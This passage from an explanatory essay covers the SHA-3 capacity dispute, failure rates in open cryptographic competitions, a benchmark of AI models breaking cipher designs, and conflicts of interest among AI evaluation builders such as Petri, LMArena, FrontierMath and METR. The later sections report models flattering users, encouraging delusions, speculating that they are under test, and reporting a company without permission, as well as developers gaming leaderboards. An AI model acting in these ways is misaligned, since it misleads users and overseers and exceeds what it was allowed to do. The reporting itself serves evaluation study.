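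SHA-3 does well on the test. NIST's call required designers to explain their constants, and Keccak's come from a short rule that anyone can rerun. SHA-2 also does better than its NSA origins might suggest, since SHA-256 takes its 64 main constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. A designer could still hide a weakness in the structure of a hash function, but neither function has unexplained numbers like P and Q.

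### The 2013 dispute over capacity

SHA-3 was unfinished when the Snowden documents appeared, and NIST was planning to change it. In his August 2013 talk, Kelsey proposed reducing Keccak's capacity, the part of the running value that never mixes directly with the message. The designers had submitted four versions, each with a capacity twice the length of its digest. NIST wanted only two capacities, 256 and 512 bits.

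The table shows what would have happened to each version. Each resistance figure is half the capacity, or the brute-force limit if that is lower.

| Function | Capacity, submitted → proposed | Message bits per block | Preimage resistance (bits) | Collision resistance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 448 → 256 | 1,152 → 1,344 | 224 → 128 | 112, unchanged |
| SHA3-256 | 512 → 256 | 1,088 → 1,344 | 256 → 128 | 128, unchanged |
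| SHA3-384 | 768 → 512 | 832 → 1,088 | 384 → 256 | 192, unchanged |
| SHA3-512 | 1,024 → 512 | 576 → 1,088 | 512 → 256 | 256, unchanged |

NIST's main reason for reducing the capacity was speed, since larger blocks mean less scrambling for the same message. SHA3-256 would have handled about 24% more message per block and SHA3-512 about 89% more. Kelsey also wanted each function to have a single security level against every kind of attack. Under the original rules, SHA3-256 offers 128 bits against collisions and 256 against preimages, so users have to know which attack matters to them. He found it hard to see why Keccak needed four capacities.

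The argument for the change was most convincing to people who already accepted 128-bit security. Finding a collision in SHA3-256 takes about 2^128 operations at either capacity. If an attacker could do that much work, the function would already be unsafe for signatures, so it seems odd to require far more protection against preimages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, commenting on Schneier's blog, noted that nobody had described a likely situation in which the lower preimage resistance would cause a practical problem. But he also pointed out that NIST had many other standards aimed at 256-bit security, and he was torn.

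Some uses of a hash function depend only on preimage resistance. A person who replaced SHA-256 with the proposed SHA3-256 in one of these would have lost half the bits of protection without any change in the length of the digest. Critics also worried about quantum computers, which could in theory search 2^128 possibilities in about 2^64 steps. (The steps would have to run largely one after another, so this is less alarming than it sounds.)

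NIST's call for entries contained grounds both for and against the change. In it, NIST reserved the right to choose a different balance of security and speed from the one the designers recommended, as long as it consulted them. But NIST also set a minimum of about n bits of preimage resistance for an n-bit digest, which the proposed SHA3-256 would not have met, and warned that it would treat any result showing such a shortfall as a serious attack.

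The Keccak team defended NIST. The proposal had come out of their discussions with NIST, and they pointed out that their original submission had offered a capacity of 256 bits as an option. NIST had not changed the scrambling, so the existing analysis of it still applied. The team also considered it meaningless to claim security levels above 256 bits. As the criticism continued, they suggested a compromise in which every version would have a capacity of 512 bits. This would have left SHA3-256 as they had submitted it and still made SHA3-512 much faster.

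Schneier (2013), in *Will Keccak = SHA-3?*, urged NIST to standardise Keccak exactly as submitted. Keccak had beaten his own design, Skein, and he called it a good choice. His original post of 1 October wrongly stated that NIST had made internal changes to the algorithm. He corrected this four days later and added that he did not think the NSA had suggested NIST's actual changes or would find the new version easier to break. He thought NIST had found a better balance between security and speed. "My problem with the changes isn't cryptographic, it's perceptual," he wrote. He feared that security specialists no longer trusted the NSA and would reject the altered function, so nobody would use SHA-3.

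Several readers of the post were more concerned about the procedure. One, posting as Brian, argued that other teams might have submitted different designs if NIST had asked for less preimage resistance. Bernstein had slowed down CubeHash to meet that requirement, which supports this objection. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, contrasted SHA-3 with AES, which he said people trusted partly because NIST had adopted the winning cipher unchanged. Brian also worried that suspicion might drive people away from a sound hash function without a good cryptographic reason.

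In November 2013 NIST relented and proposed restoring the original capacities for all four functions, and it kept them in the final 2015 standard. It did not adopt the Keccak team's compromise, even though that would have removed most of the speed penalty while keeping at least 224 bits of preimage resistance. Returning to exactly what the designers had submitted was easier to explain to people looking for signs of interference.

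The 2015 standard still includes the faster option under another name. Its SHAKE128 and SHAKE256 functions produce digests of any length and have capacities of 256 and 512 bits. SHAKE128 with a 256-bit output has the same capacity and security levels as the SHA3-256 that NIST had proposed. The dispute changed which version people get when they ask for the direct replacement for SHA-256.

Bernstein thinks a secure but slow function can harm security, because users who find SHA-3 too slow may choose something weak or use no protection at all. His complaint applies mostly to SHA3-512, which takes in little more than half as much message per block as it would have under NIST's proposal. For SHA3-256, restoring the security level reduced that amount by only about a fifth. Bernstein was not defending the lowest setting, and during the dispute he suggested on NIST's mailing list that NIST add a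 version with a capacity of 576 bits, which gives 288 bits of resistance to general attacks.

### Do people trust SHA-3 more than SHA-2?

Most people have not moved to SHA-3, as they might be expected to if they trusted it more because it came from outside the NSA. The certificates that identify websites to browsers rely on SHA-2, and the industry's rules for those certificates do not allow SHA-3 signatures. Bitcoin also uses SHA-256, which is part of SHA-2. The cryptocurrency Ethereum uses Keccak, but in a version from before the final standard that produces different digests from SHA3-256.

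SHA-3 has spread more as a component of other standards. In 2024 NIST published its first standards for encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use SHA-3 functions, so a browser that sets up a connection with ML-KEM runs SHA-3 even if the website's certificate uses SHA-2. NIST and the designers of these schemes were evidently comfortable relying on SHA-3. They also had a practical reason to use it, since the schemes need long streams of random-looking data and SHA-3's SHAKE functions can produce output of any length.

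NIST approves both SHA-2 and SHA-3 for federal use, and its policy favours neither. It plans to end the use of SHA-1 by the end of 2030 and replace it with either SHA-2 or SHA-3.

These facts do not prove that people trust SHA-2 more. SHA-2 became a standard in 2002, 13 years before SHA-3, and many processors have special instructions that make SHA-256 fast. An engineer can fully trust SHA-3 and still see no reason to replace SHA-2 when it works. The widespread use of SHA-2 does show that NSA authorship did not stop people from accepting a hash function, even after 2013.

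The competition to find a backup for SHA-2 also ended up improving opinions of SHA-2 itself. William Burr, who managed the NIST group that writes cryptographic standards, told Route Fifty in December 2007 that "the structure is crumbling, but it hasn't fallen down," referring to SHA-1 and SHA-2. In *The NIST Hash Competition*, he wrote that SHA-2 was not under immediate threat but that its long-term viability was in question. By the time NIST chose Keccak, nobody had broken SHA-2, and its security margin was larger than those of three of the finalists. Kelsey expected SHA-2 and SHA-3 to coexist.

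### Where the trust came from

As SHA-2's reputation improved, the main change was that cryptanalysts had spent more years trying to break it. The improvement can't have come from its designer, which was still the NSA and had not published a full account of its design decisions in the meantime. SHA-2 is probably the best evidence that sustained public attack can create trust that doesn't depend on who designed the standard. Surviving years of attack doesn't guarantee security, since SHA-1 had been a standard for about ten years before Wang's team broke it.

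Readers of Schneier's post had a similar argument about a rumour that the secure-communications company Silent Circle would replace AES with Twofish, a losing AES finalist that Schneier had helped to design. Brian, who had worried about the suspicion of SHA-3, called this a silly move, because cryptanalysts had studied AES far more than Twofish since the competition. He trusted that analysis, and didn't trust the AES designers any more than Schneier's team.

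Published reasons seem to matter most when a design is new. In 1977 nobody outside the project could tell whether the changes to the DES tables strengthened the cipher or hid a trapdoor, and the suspicion lasted until researchers worked out the answer. IBM and the NSA could have avoided much of that suspicion by explaining the tables at the start, but they would also have revealed a method of attack that the NSA may have wanted to keep secret. Keccak's designers published their reasons with the design, so cryptanalysts could start checking them immediately, whereas trust in SHA-2 has had to build more slowly.

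The designer's identity matters more if the design leaves room for a trapdoor. The NSA produced both SHA-2, which people still rely on, and Dual_EC_DRBG, which they abandoned. Users couldn't check whether the agency had kept a secret multiplier relating Dual_EC_DRBG's constants, P and Q, so they had to decide whether to trust the agency. They could judge SHA-2 by whether anyone had found an attack. Having outside designers spared SHA-3 some suspicion from the start, but this advantage probably shrinks as a function survives more years of analysis.

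None of this helps much if the organiser ignores what outsiders find. Researchers identified the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST published its standard, and they described it openly a year later. NIST kept the generator for another six years because it deferred to the NSA. In the capacity dispute, by contrast, Keccak had the same designers, scrambling and published analysis in October 2013 as it had a year earlier. The capacity had changed, and Schneier considered that an improvement, but he objected because people had lost confidence in NIST.

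In 2014, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The committee also strongly encouraged open competitions where appropriate. In its 2015 response, NIST agreed to use competitions when experts had not yet settled on the best approach, though it warned that they take a lot of time and resources. It put an additional $6 million into cryptography and related security work, and promised to publish all comments on its draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also began revising its memorandum with the NSA, but did not propose to stop consulting the agency.

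## How often do open competitions select a design that later breaks?

When the 2014 committee encouraged NIST to hold more competitions, hardly anyone had studied how often they select a design that later breaks. Bernstein lists six cryptographic competitions that had finished by January 2024, beginning with DES, whose organisers selected 18 designs. He reports an outright break of only one, a cipher called F-FCSR, although DES was also broken by brute force because its key was so short. This record alone can't settle the question, because one failure in 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 27%.

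### A model of the risk

Bernstein approaches it with a simple model. Let p(M) be the chance that somebody publicly breaks a design within M months of its publication, and let p(∞) be the chance that somebody ever does. Suppose an organiser waits 36 months and then picks a winner at random from the designs that nobody has broken. A fraction 1 − p(36) of all designs last that long, and a fraction p(∞) − p(36) last that long even though an attack on them exists. The chance that the winner is breakable is therefore

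(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

In Bernstein's example, researchers have published 1,000 designs. Attackers break 100 of them within 36 months and another 10 by month 180. At least 10 of the 900 designs that survived the first 36 months were therefore breakable, so the winner has at least a 10 in 900 chance of being breakable, or about 1.1%. The chance could be higher, since more designs may be broken after month 180. Bernstein points out that cryptographers worry about a 1 in 2^64 chance that a user picks a weak key, and asks why a 1% chance of a breakable standard doesn't trouble them more.

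In the model, the public eventually finds every attack that a secret attacker finds, an assumption Bernstein calls optimistic. MD5 lasted 12 years before Wang found collisions. Later, malware called Flame exploited MD5 collisions for at least two years before anyone noticed, using a variant of the attack that was new to public researchers.

Organisers usually prefer a fast design rather than picking at random, and this may raise the risk, because removing rounds makes a function both faster and easier to attack. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 designs are fast and 500 are slow. Attackers break 70 fast designs and 30 slow ones in the first 36 months, then eight more fast ones and two more slow ones later. A fast design that survives the first 36 months therefore has an 8 in 430 (1.9%) chance of being broken later, compared with 2 in 470 (0.4%) for a slow one. If a competition has even three fast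 entries, the chance that attackers break all of them in the first 36 months is about 0.3%, so the winner will almost certainly be a fast design with a 1.9% risk of being broken later.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has collected the data to show whether fast designs fail more often. Bernstein also gives an argument for speed, which is that users of a fast design can add extra rounds. In practice, designers seldom offer many extra rounds because they expect organisers to penalise slow entries. Serpent, generally seen as the runner-up in the AES competition, had more than twice as many rounds as it seemed to need. NIST judged Serpent's security margin to be high and that of Rijndael, the eventual winner, to be adequate. NIST's only complaints about Serpent concerned performance.

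### F-FCSR and SIKE

eSTREAM was a European project that ran from 2005 to 2008 to find new stream ciphers, which encrypt a message by combining it with a long string of random-looking bits. The organisers reduced 34 entries to 27, then to 16, and then selected a portfolio of eight, including F-FCSR. Researchers then showed that they could break F-FCSR very efficiently with 13 megabytes of its output, and the organisers removed it five months after they had selected it. Nobody had found the attack during three years of public analysis. In the second phase, the organisers had asked cryptanalysts to concentrate on ten other designs.

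SIKE was an entry in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography standards, which began taking entries in 2017. It let two computers agree on a secret key, and its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. The underlying scheme dated from 2011, and one advertisement for SIKE described "a decade unscathed". Cloudflare and Google had tried it in a large experiment. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study, calling it attractive for its small keys and messages.

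A few weeks later, two groups independently published fast attacks. One group recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Other researchers then improved the method and broke the largest version in 11 seconds, though its designers had meant it to withstand about 2^256 operations. SIKE had been insecure from the start, but it had seemed secure because nobody had published an attack for years.

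A cipher can also withstand this kind of analysis and still fail in use. Software often runs AES by looking up values in tables, and the time each lookup takes can reveal parts of the key. NIST and Rijndael's designers had stated that the cipher was not vulnerable to timing attacks, but other researchers proved them wrong. A large security margin would not have helped, because extra rounds don't protect against these attacks.

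### The fate of 69 post-quantum entries

The post-quantum competition had enough entries to measure failure rates. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) tracked all 69 designs that NIST accepted into the first round. He counted a design as broken if a published attack made its smallest version easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key.

| Group of designs | Number | Known to be broken by November 2023 | Share |
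|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Attackers broke 21 designs during the first round, which lasted about 13 months. Replacing 36 months with 13 in Bernstein's formula gives 12/48, so a design picked at random from the first-round survivors had at least a 25% chance of being breakable, compared with 1.1% in his example. The designs had survived for less time, and many relied on newer mathematics than hash functions do.

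Oddly, the designs NIST kept did worse than the ones it dropped. If NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, and designs failed independently, a result this bad would have had less than a 1% chance. Bernstein warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the failures were not independent. One paper broke four related designs and another broke two, so the ten failures came from about six separate discoveries.

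Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed and that fast designs may be weaker. Alternatively, cryptanalysts may have paid more attention to the designs NIST had kept, so the dropped ones look better only because fewer people attacked them. His data can't separate these explanations.

The 36% is also not the failure rate for winners. NIST held further rounds, and none of the four designs it chose for standardisation in July 2022 is among the 33. Bernstein judged each design as first submitted and in its smallest version, and some attacks don't work on the larger or repaired versions. But he counted every doubtful case as unbroken, so the true share of breakable designs could be much higher. He had his own entries in the competition, but he published his data and scripts so that others could check the tally. He did not compare competitions with other ways of choosing a standard,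 so his figures don't show that NIST would have done better without a competition.

### Too few attackers

In his survey of competitions, Bernstein argues that attacks often take years to find because few people can do the work. A competition attracts some of these experts, but it also attracts designs that nobody would otherwise have written. If 100 cryptanalysts divided their time evenly among SHA-3's 51 first-round designs, each design would get about two of them, and with twice as many entries each would get one. In practice, many cryptanalysts go for the fastest designs, which they expect to be easier to break and more likely to win. Other designs, such as Fugue, get almost no attention.

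Competitions usually deal with this by cutting the field in stages. The same 100 people could put 20 on each of SHA-3's five finalists, though they may still have too little time. In the AES competition, NIST set the deadline for final comments nine months after it named five finalists, and it announced the winner five months after that deadline. European experts who advised NIST called the security analysis of those finalists very limited compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES. In CAESAR, a later competition for ciphers that also detect tampering, the analysis took about five years, and 59 months after the organisers chose six designs, nobody had publicly broken any of them.

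Defenders of competitions can also argue that a competition exists to expose flawed designs before anyone adopts them. Attackers broke 21 designs in the first post-quantum round with little harm done, and they broke SIKE before NIST had made it a standard. A high failure rate is then a sign that people are attacking the entries. This argument works well for the designs that attackers broke, but it gives no assurance about the ones they neglected. SIKE was also a close call, because NIST was still considering it for standardisation when attackers broke it.

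### AI models as attackers

AI models could ease the shortage. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., July 2026) tested five models on attacking 191 designs. Nearly all the designs came from NIST's competitions, and most had lost, including 50 of the hash functions that Keccak beat. Researchers already knew a practical attack on 49 of the designs. They knew of none on almost all of the other 142, so the benchmark also includes three weakened versions of each, for instance with fewer rounds or shorter keys.

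Each model received a design's source code and had two hours to write an attack program. A separate computer process held the secret keys and answered only the queries that the attack's rules allowed. The researchers then ran the finished program against fresh secrets, so a model could not pass by describing an attack that didn't work. If a lucky guess could win half the time, the program had to win at least 17 of 20 trials. A design counted as broken if a model succeeded in either of two attempts.

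| Model | Broken, of 49 with known practical attacks | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |

Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models, but favouritism could have had little effect on these counts because the check was automatic.

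Most of the successful attacks in the last column were against weakened versions of the designs. The models together broke 14 of the 142 designs at full strength. Ten of those attacks exploited bugs in the submitted code, two exploited gaps in the written specification, and only two exposed a real flaw in the design.

One was in SpoC, which had competed in NIST's contest for cryptography on small devices. SpoC normally begins by scrambling a starting value that contains the key, but it skips this step when the input is empty. Two models independently found that one query with an empty message and one with a short message together reveal the whole internal state after a single scrambling. Anyone can reverse that scrambling to recover the key. Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this attack.

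The other flaw was in KINDI, a post-quantum entry. Its designers had left out a standard safety check because they had a proof that it was unnecessary, but Mythos 5 found an attack that exposed an error in the proof. Bernstein's tally had counted KINDI among the 18 designs that NIST dropped and nobody had broken. Its failure fits the idea that some of those designs looked sound because people had stopped attacking them.

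The results for the 49 known breaks are harder to interpret because the models may have remembered published attacks. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. No model rediscovered that attack, but two found a simpler one that needed at least 25 varied outputs from the scheme, whereas the published attack works with 11.

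With 16 hours per design instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49, including SIKE, which took it 8.9 hours using the published attack. In most of the additional cases, it had found the weakness within two hours but had not finished the program. Models also improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had broken only nine of the 49.

An organiser could use such models to give every entry the same minimum scrutiny, including slow or unfashionable designs. At 16 hours each, 64 entries would take 1,024 hours of machine time, which could run in parallel. Human experts could then start from designs whose coding errors and simpler flaws had already been removed. But the models may share blind spots, so a hundred runs of one model may find fewer flaws than a hundred independent experts would. The benchmark also covers only attacks that a computer can carry out in practice, which excludes many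 of the attacks used to assess SHA-3's security margins. AI could also help people write more entries, and reviewing those would take up some of the time it saves.

### Where the post-quantum process stands

NIST (2024) published three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about module lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A single mathematical advance could therefore weaken both. The third, SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions instead, but its signatures are much larger than ML-DSA's.

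In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which had been in the fourth round alongside SIKE, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC uses different mathematics from ML-KEM. NIST's October 2026 transition report (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*) still lists the HQC standard as under development and mentions no plans for another key-exchange backup, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

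The need for a backup became more pressing on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some module-lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their actual sizes, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far out of reach. But it means that larger keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. The panel expected improvements to the attack soon. It advised people to continue moving to the new standards and urged NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

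Older cryptography is at more immediate risk. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

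The statement describes the usual basis for confidence in cryptography, which is that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." How much trust they earn depends on how skilled and numerous the attackers are. Suppose 30% of a competition's entries have a fatal flaw, about the share that attackers broke in the first post-quantum round. If the attackers would find 90% of such flaws, a surviving entry has about a 4% chance of being flawed. If they would find only half, the chance is about 18%. If nobody attacks an entry, the chance stays at 30%, however many years it survives.

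## Who builds AI evaluation and interpretability tools, and what do they stand to gain?

An open competition for AI safety tools would probably draw entries from a government institute, a few nonprofits, several start-ups and the companies whose models the tools test. These groups are also best able to find flaws in one another's entries. Nearly all of them stand to gain or lose from the tools' results.

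### The main builders in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, created an evaluation tool called Inspect. According to the tool's documentation, a test can include extra steps between the question and the marking, such as asking the model to criticise its first answer. In one example, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model is asked where she will look for it. Because the model may answer in several sentences, another AI model marks whether the answer amounts to "pantry".

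The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year in funding. It gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell the code. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, still names the institute as the author. A separate group, Arcadia Impact, maintains Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests that had more than 90 entries by September 2025.

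Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, such as an employee asking the model to hide an accounting error. An AI model called the auditor invents the details, plays the people involved and simulates any software the tested model tries to use. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic no longer controls Petri's development. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that the company had passed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is the third version.

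METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors provide most of its income, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant free access to those companies' models. Apollo Research, which started as a nonprofit in 2023, tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals.

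Several companies sell related tools or services:

| Company | What it makes | Ownership and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Attacks on AI models, partly through public contests, and software to block such attacks | Founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers; sells to AI developers. Co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability tools | Private investors, including Anthropic |
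| Artificial Analysis | Comparisons of models' ability, speed and price | Sells subscriptions and private testing, including to AI companies |
| Scale AI | Model rankings and test sets | Sells training data to developers; Meta bought 49% in June 2025 |
| LMArena | A ranking based on users' votes | Began at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025 and now sells evaluations to developers |

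Scale AI shows why it isn't enough to check an evaluator's ownership once. Before June 2025, Scale supplied many of the companies it ranked. That month Meta, one of those companies, acquired nearly half of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Even if Scale's code and questions stayed the same, the reasons for trusting them had changed.

### Being scored by one's own tool

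For its first Petri results, Anthropic tested 14 models from several developers in 111 situations. Its own newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Some models from other developers scored nearly three times as high. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which made precise comparisons difficult.

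Anthropic also published unfavourable results about its own models, which it would presumably have left out if it were crudely trying to make Claude look good. Claude Opus 3, an older model, was among the worst for flattery and for encouraging users' delusions. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave seven models access to a fictional company's files containing evidence of wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most inclined to report the company without permission, and GPT-5 was the least.

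A subtler advantage could arise without any such attempt. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If its engineers fix the problems Petri finds, later Claude models will do better on Petri, and the improvement may be real. But the problems Petri misses will remain, so the score may improve more than the behaviour. A rival that relies on a different tool will have fixed different problems, and will score worse on Petri even if its model is equally safe.

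Anthropic reduced its reliance on its own models as examiners in *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each played the auditor in 181 situations, producing 362 transcripts for each model tested. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored every transcript separately, giving each model 1,086 scores. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results.

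Using judges from rival companies makes it harder for one company's model to favour its relatives, but it doesn't settle which situations belong in the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its mix of situations is "largely arbitrary" and affects the absolute scores, which it says are mainly useful for comparing models. But the comparison can depend on the mix too. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of situations that tempt it to deceive and 2% of those that tempt it to flatter, while model B does the reverse. If 80 of 100 situations concern deception and the rest flattery, A's overall rate is 8.4% and B's is 3.6%. If 80 concern flattery and the rest deception, the figures swap.

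### Selling to the companies being scored

An evaluator paid by a developer may worry about losing a customer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit. The paper compares nine US auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and company accounts, and finds that public bodies did more of the work where the risks to outsiders were high and the companies' claims were costly to verify. It doesn't measure which regimes worked best.

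The best-known dispute over such a relationship in AI concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. It measures ability rather than safety, but the conflict of interest would be the same for a safety test. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when the leading models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

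In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

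Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems in Epoch's April 2025 test, but Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

The 50 reserved problems could expose a large leak but not a small one. If a model's score of 25% on the other problems reflected its real ability, it would be expected to solve 12 or 13 of the 50, give or take about three. Solving only five would be good evidence that the score was inflated, but solving ten could easily be bad luck.

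OpenAI had ordinary reasons to pay for the problems. Expert mathematicians are expensive, and a developer needs difficult tests to measure its progress. Secrecy did the most damage to trust, because readers who saw the 25% figure in December had no reason to ask who owned the questions.

The dispute over LMArena was about unequal access to the tool. On its website, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, so that an AI model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. With a 100-point lead, it should win about 64% of them.

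*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) found that LMArena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved each rating by ten points, the highest rating would be expected to land about 20 points above the model's true level. A 20-point gap normally corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but it could change the order of closely matched models.

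The study also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from users' votes and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. Such data can help a developer train a model to suit LMArena's users. In the researchers' experiments, training on it raised performance on a related test by as much as 112%.

LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors and that it had disclosed its policy on private testing in March 2024. It argued that any developer could submit several versions, and that choosing the one people liked best was a normal way to improve a product. It also said that new votes after a model's release would correct a rating inflated by luck. This is a reasonable answer to the example above, where the extra 20 points came from luck, but not to the complaint about data. A developer that learns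 more about LMArena's voters can keep its advantage however many new votes arrive.

LMArena did not start selling evaluations until later in 2025, so pressure from customers can't fully explain the policy. But its income now comes partly from developers that care about their ranking, which makes such a policy harder to defend. Several of the critics had a stake too, because they worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models LMArena ranked.

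### Depending on developers for access

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, and might not get it again after publishing embarrassing findings. Cryptanalysts don't have this problem, because they can attack a hash function using only its published specification.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn with unusually good access, and how little of it may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models improve unusually fast has less time to discover their dangers.

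METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

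Readers have little basis for choosing between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

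Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Safety is a plausible reason for this, since METR was studying what makes AI research faster, but a company would also want it for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't separate the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already given both reasons for keeping some information private. It argued that a company could be accountable without publishing everything by giving evaluators deep access and letting them publish reasoned conclusions.

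Evaluators can get access to AI companies without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Access has not kept METR from criticising Anthropic either. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, Apollo Research advised against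 releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic published the advice.

These cases are encouraging, but in each one the developer had agreed to admit the evaluator. The public doesn't see which evaluations companies prevented by refusing access. Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, but anyone who evaluates a company from the inside depends on it to some extent.

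*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is general. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary benchmark because its questions and code are public. When a company concludes that its model is safe enough to release, outsiders often get only a summary and a few examples. The most important claims are therefore often the hardest to check. The paper proposes that a confidential panel should examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish, and that researchers shouldn't be able to use evidence even the panel can't see to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

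### Gaining from alarming or reassuring results

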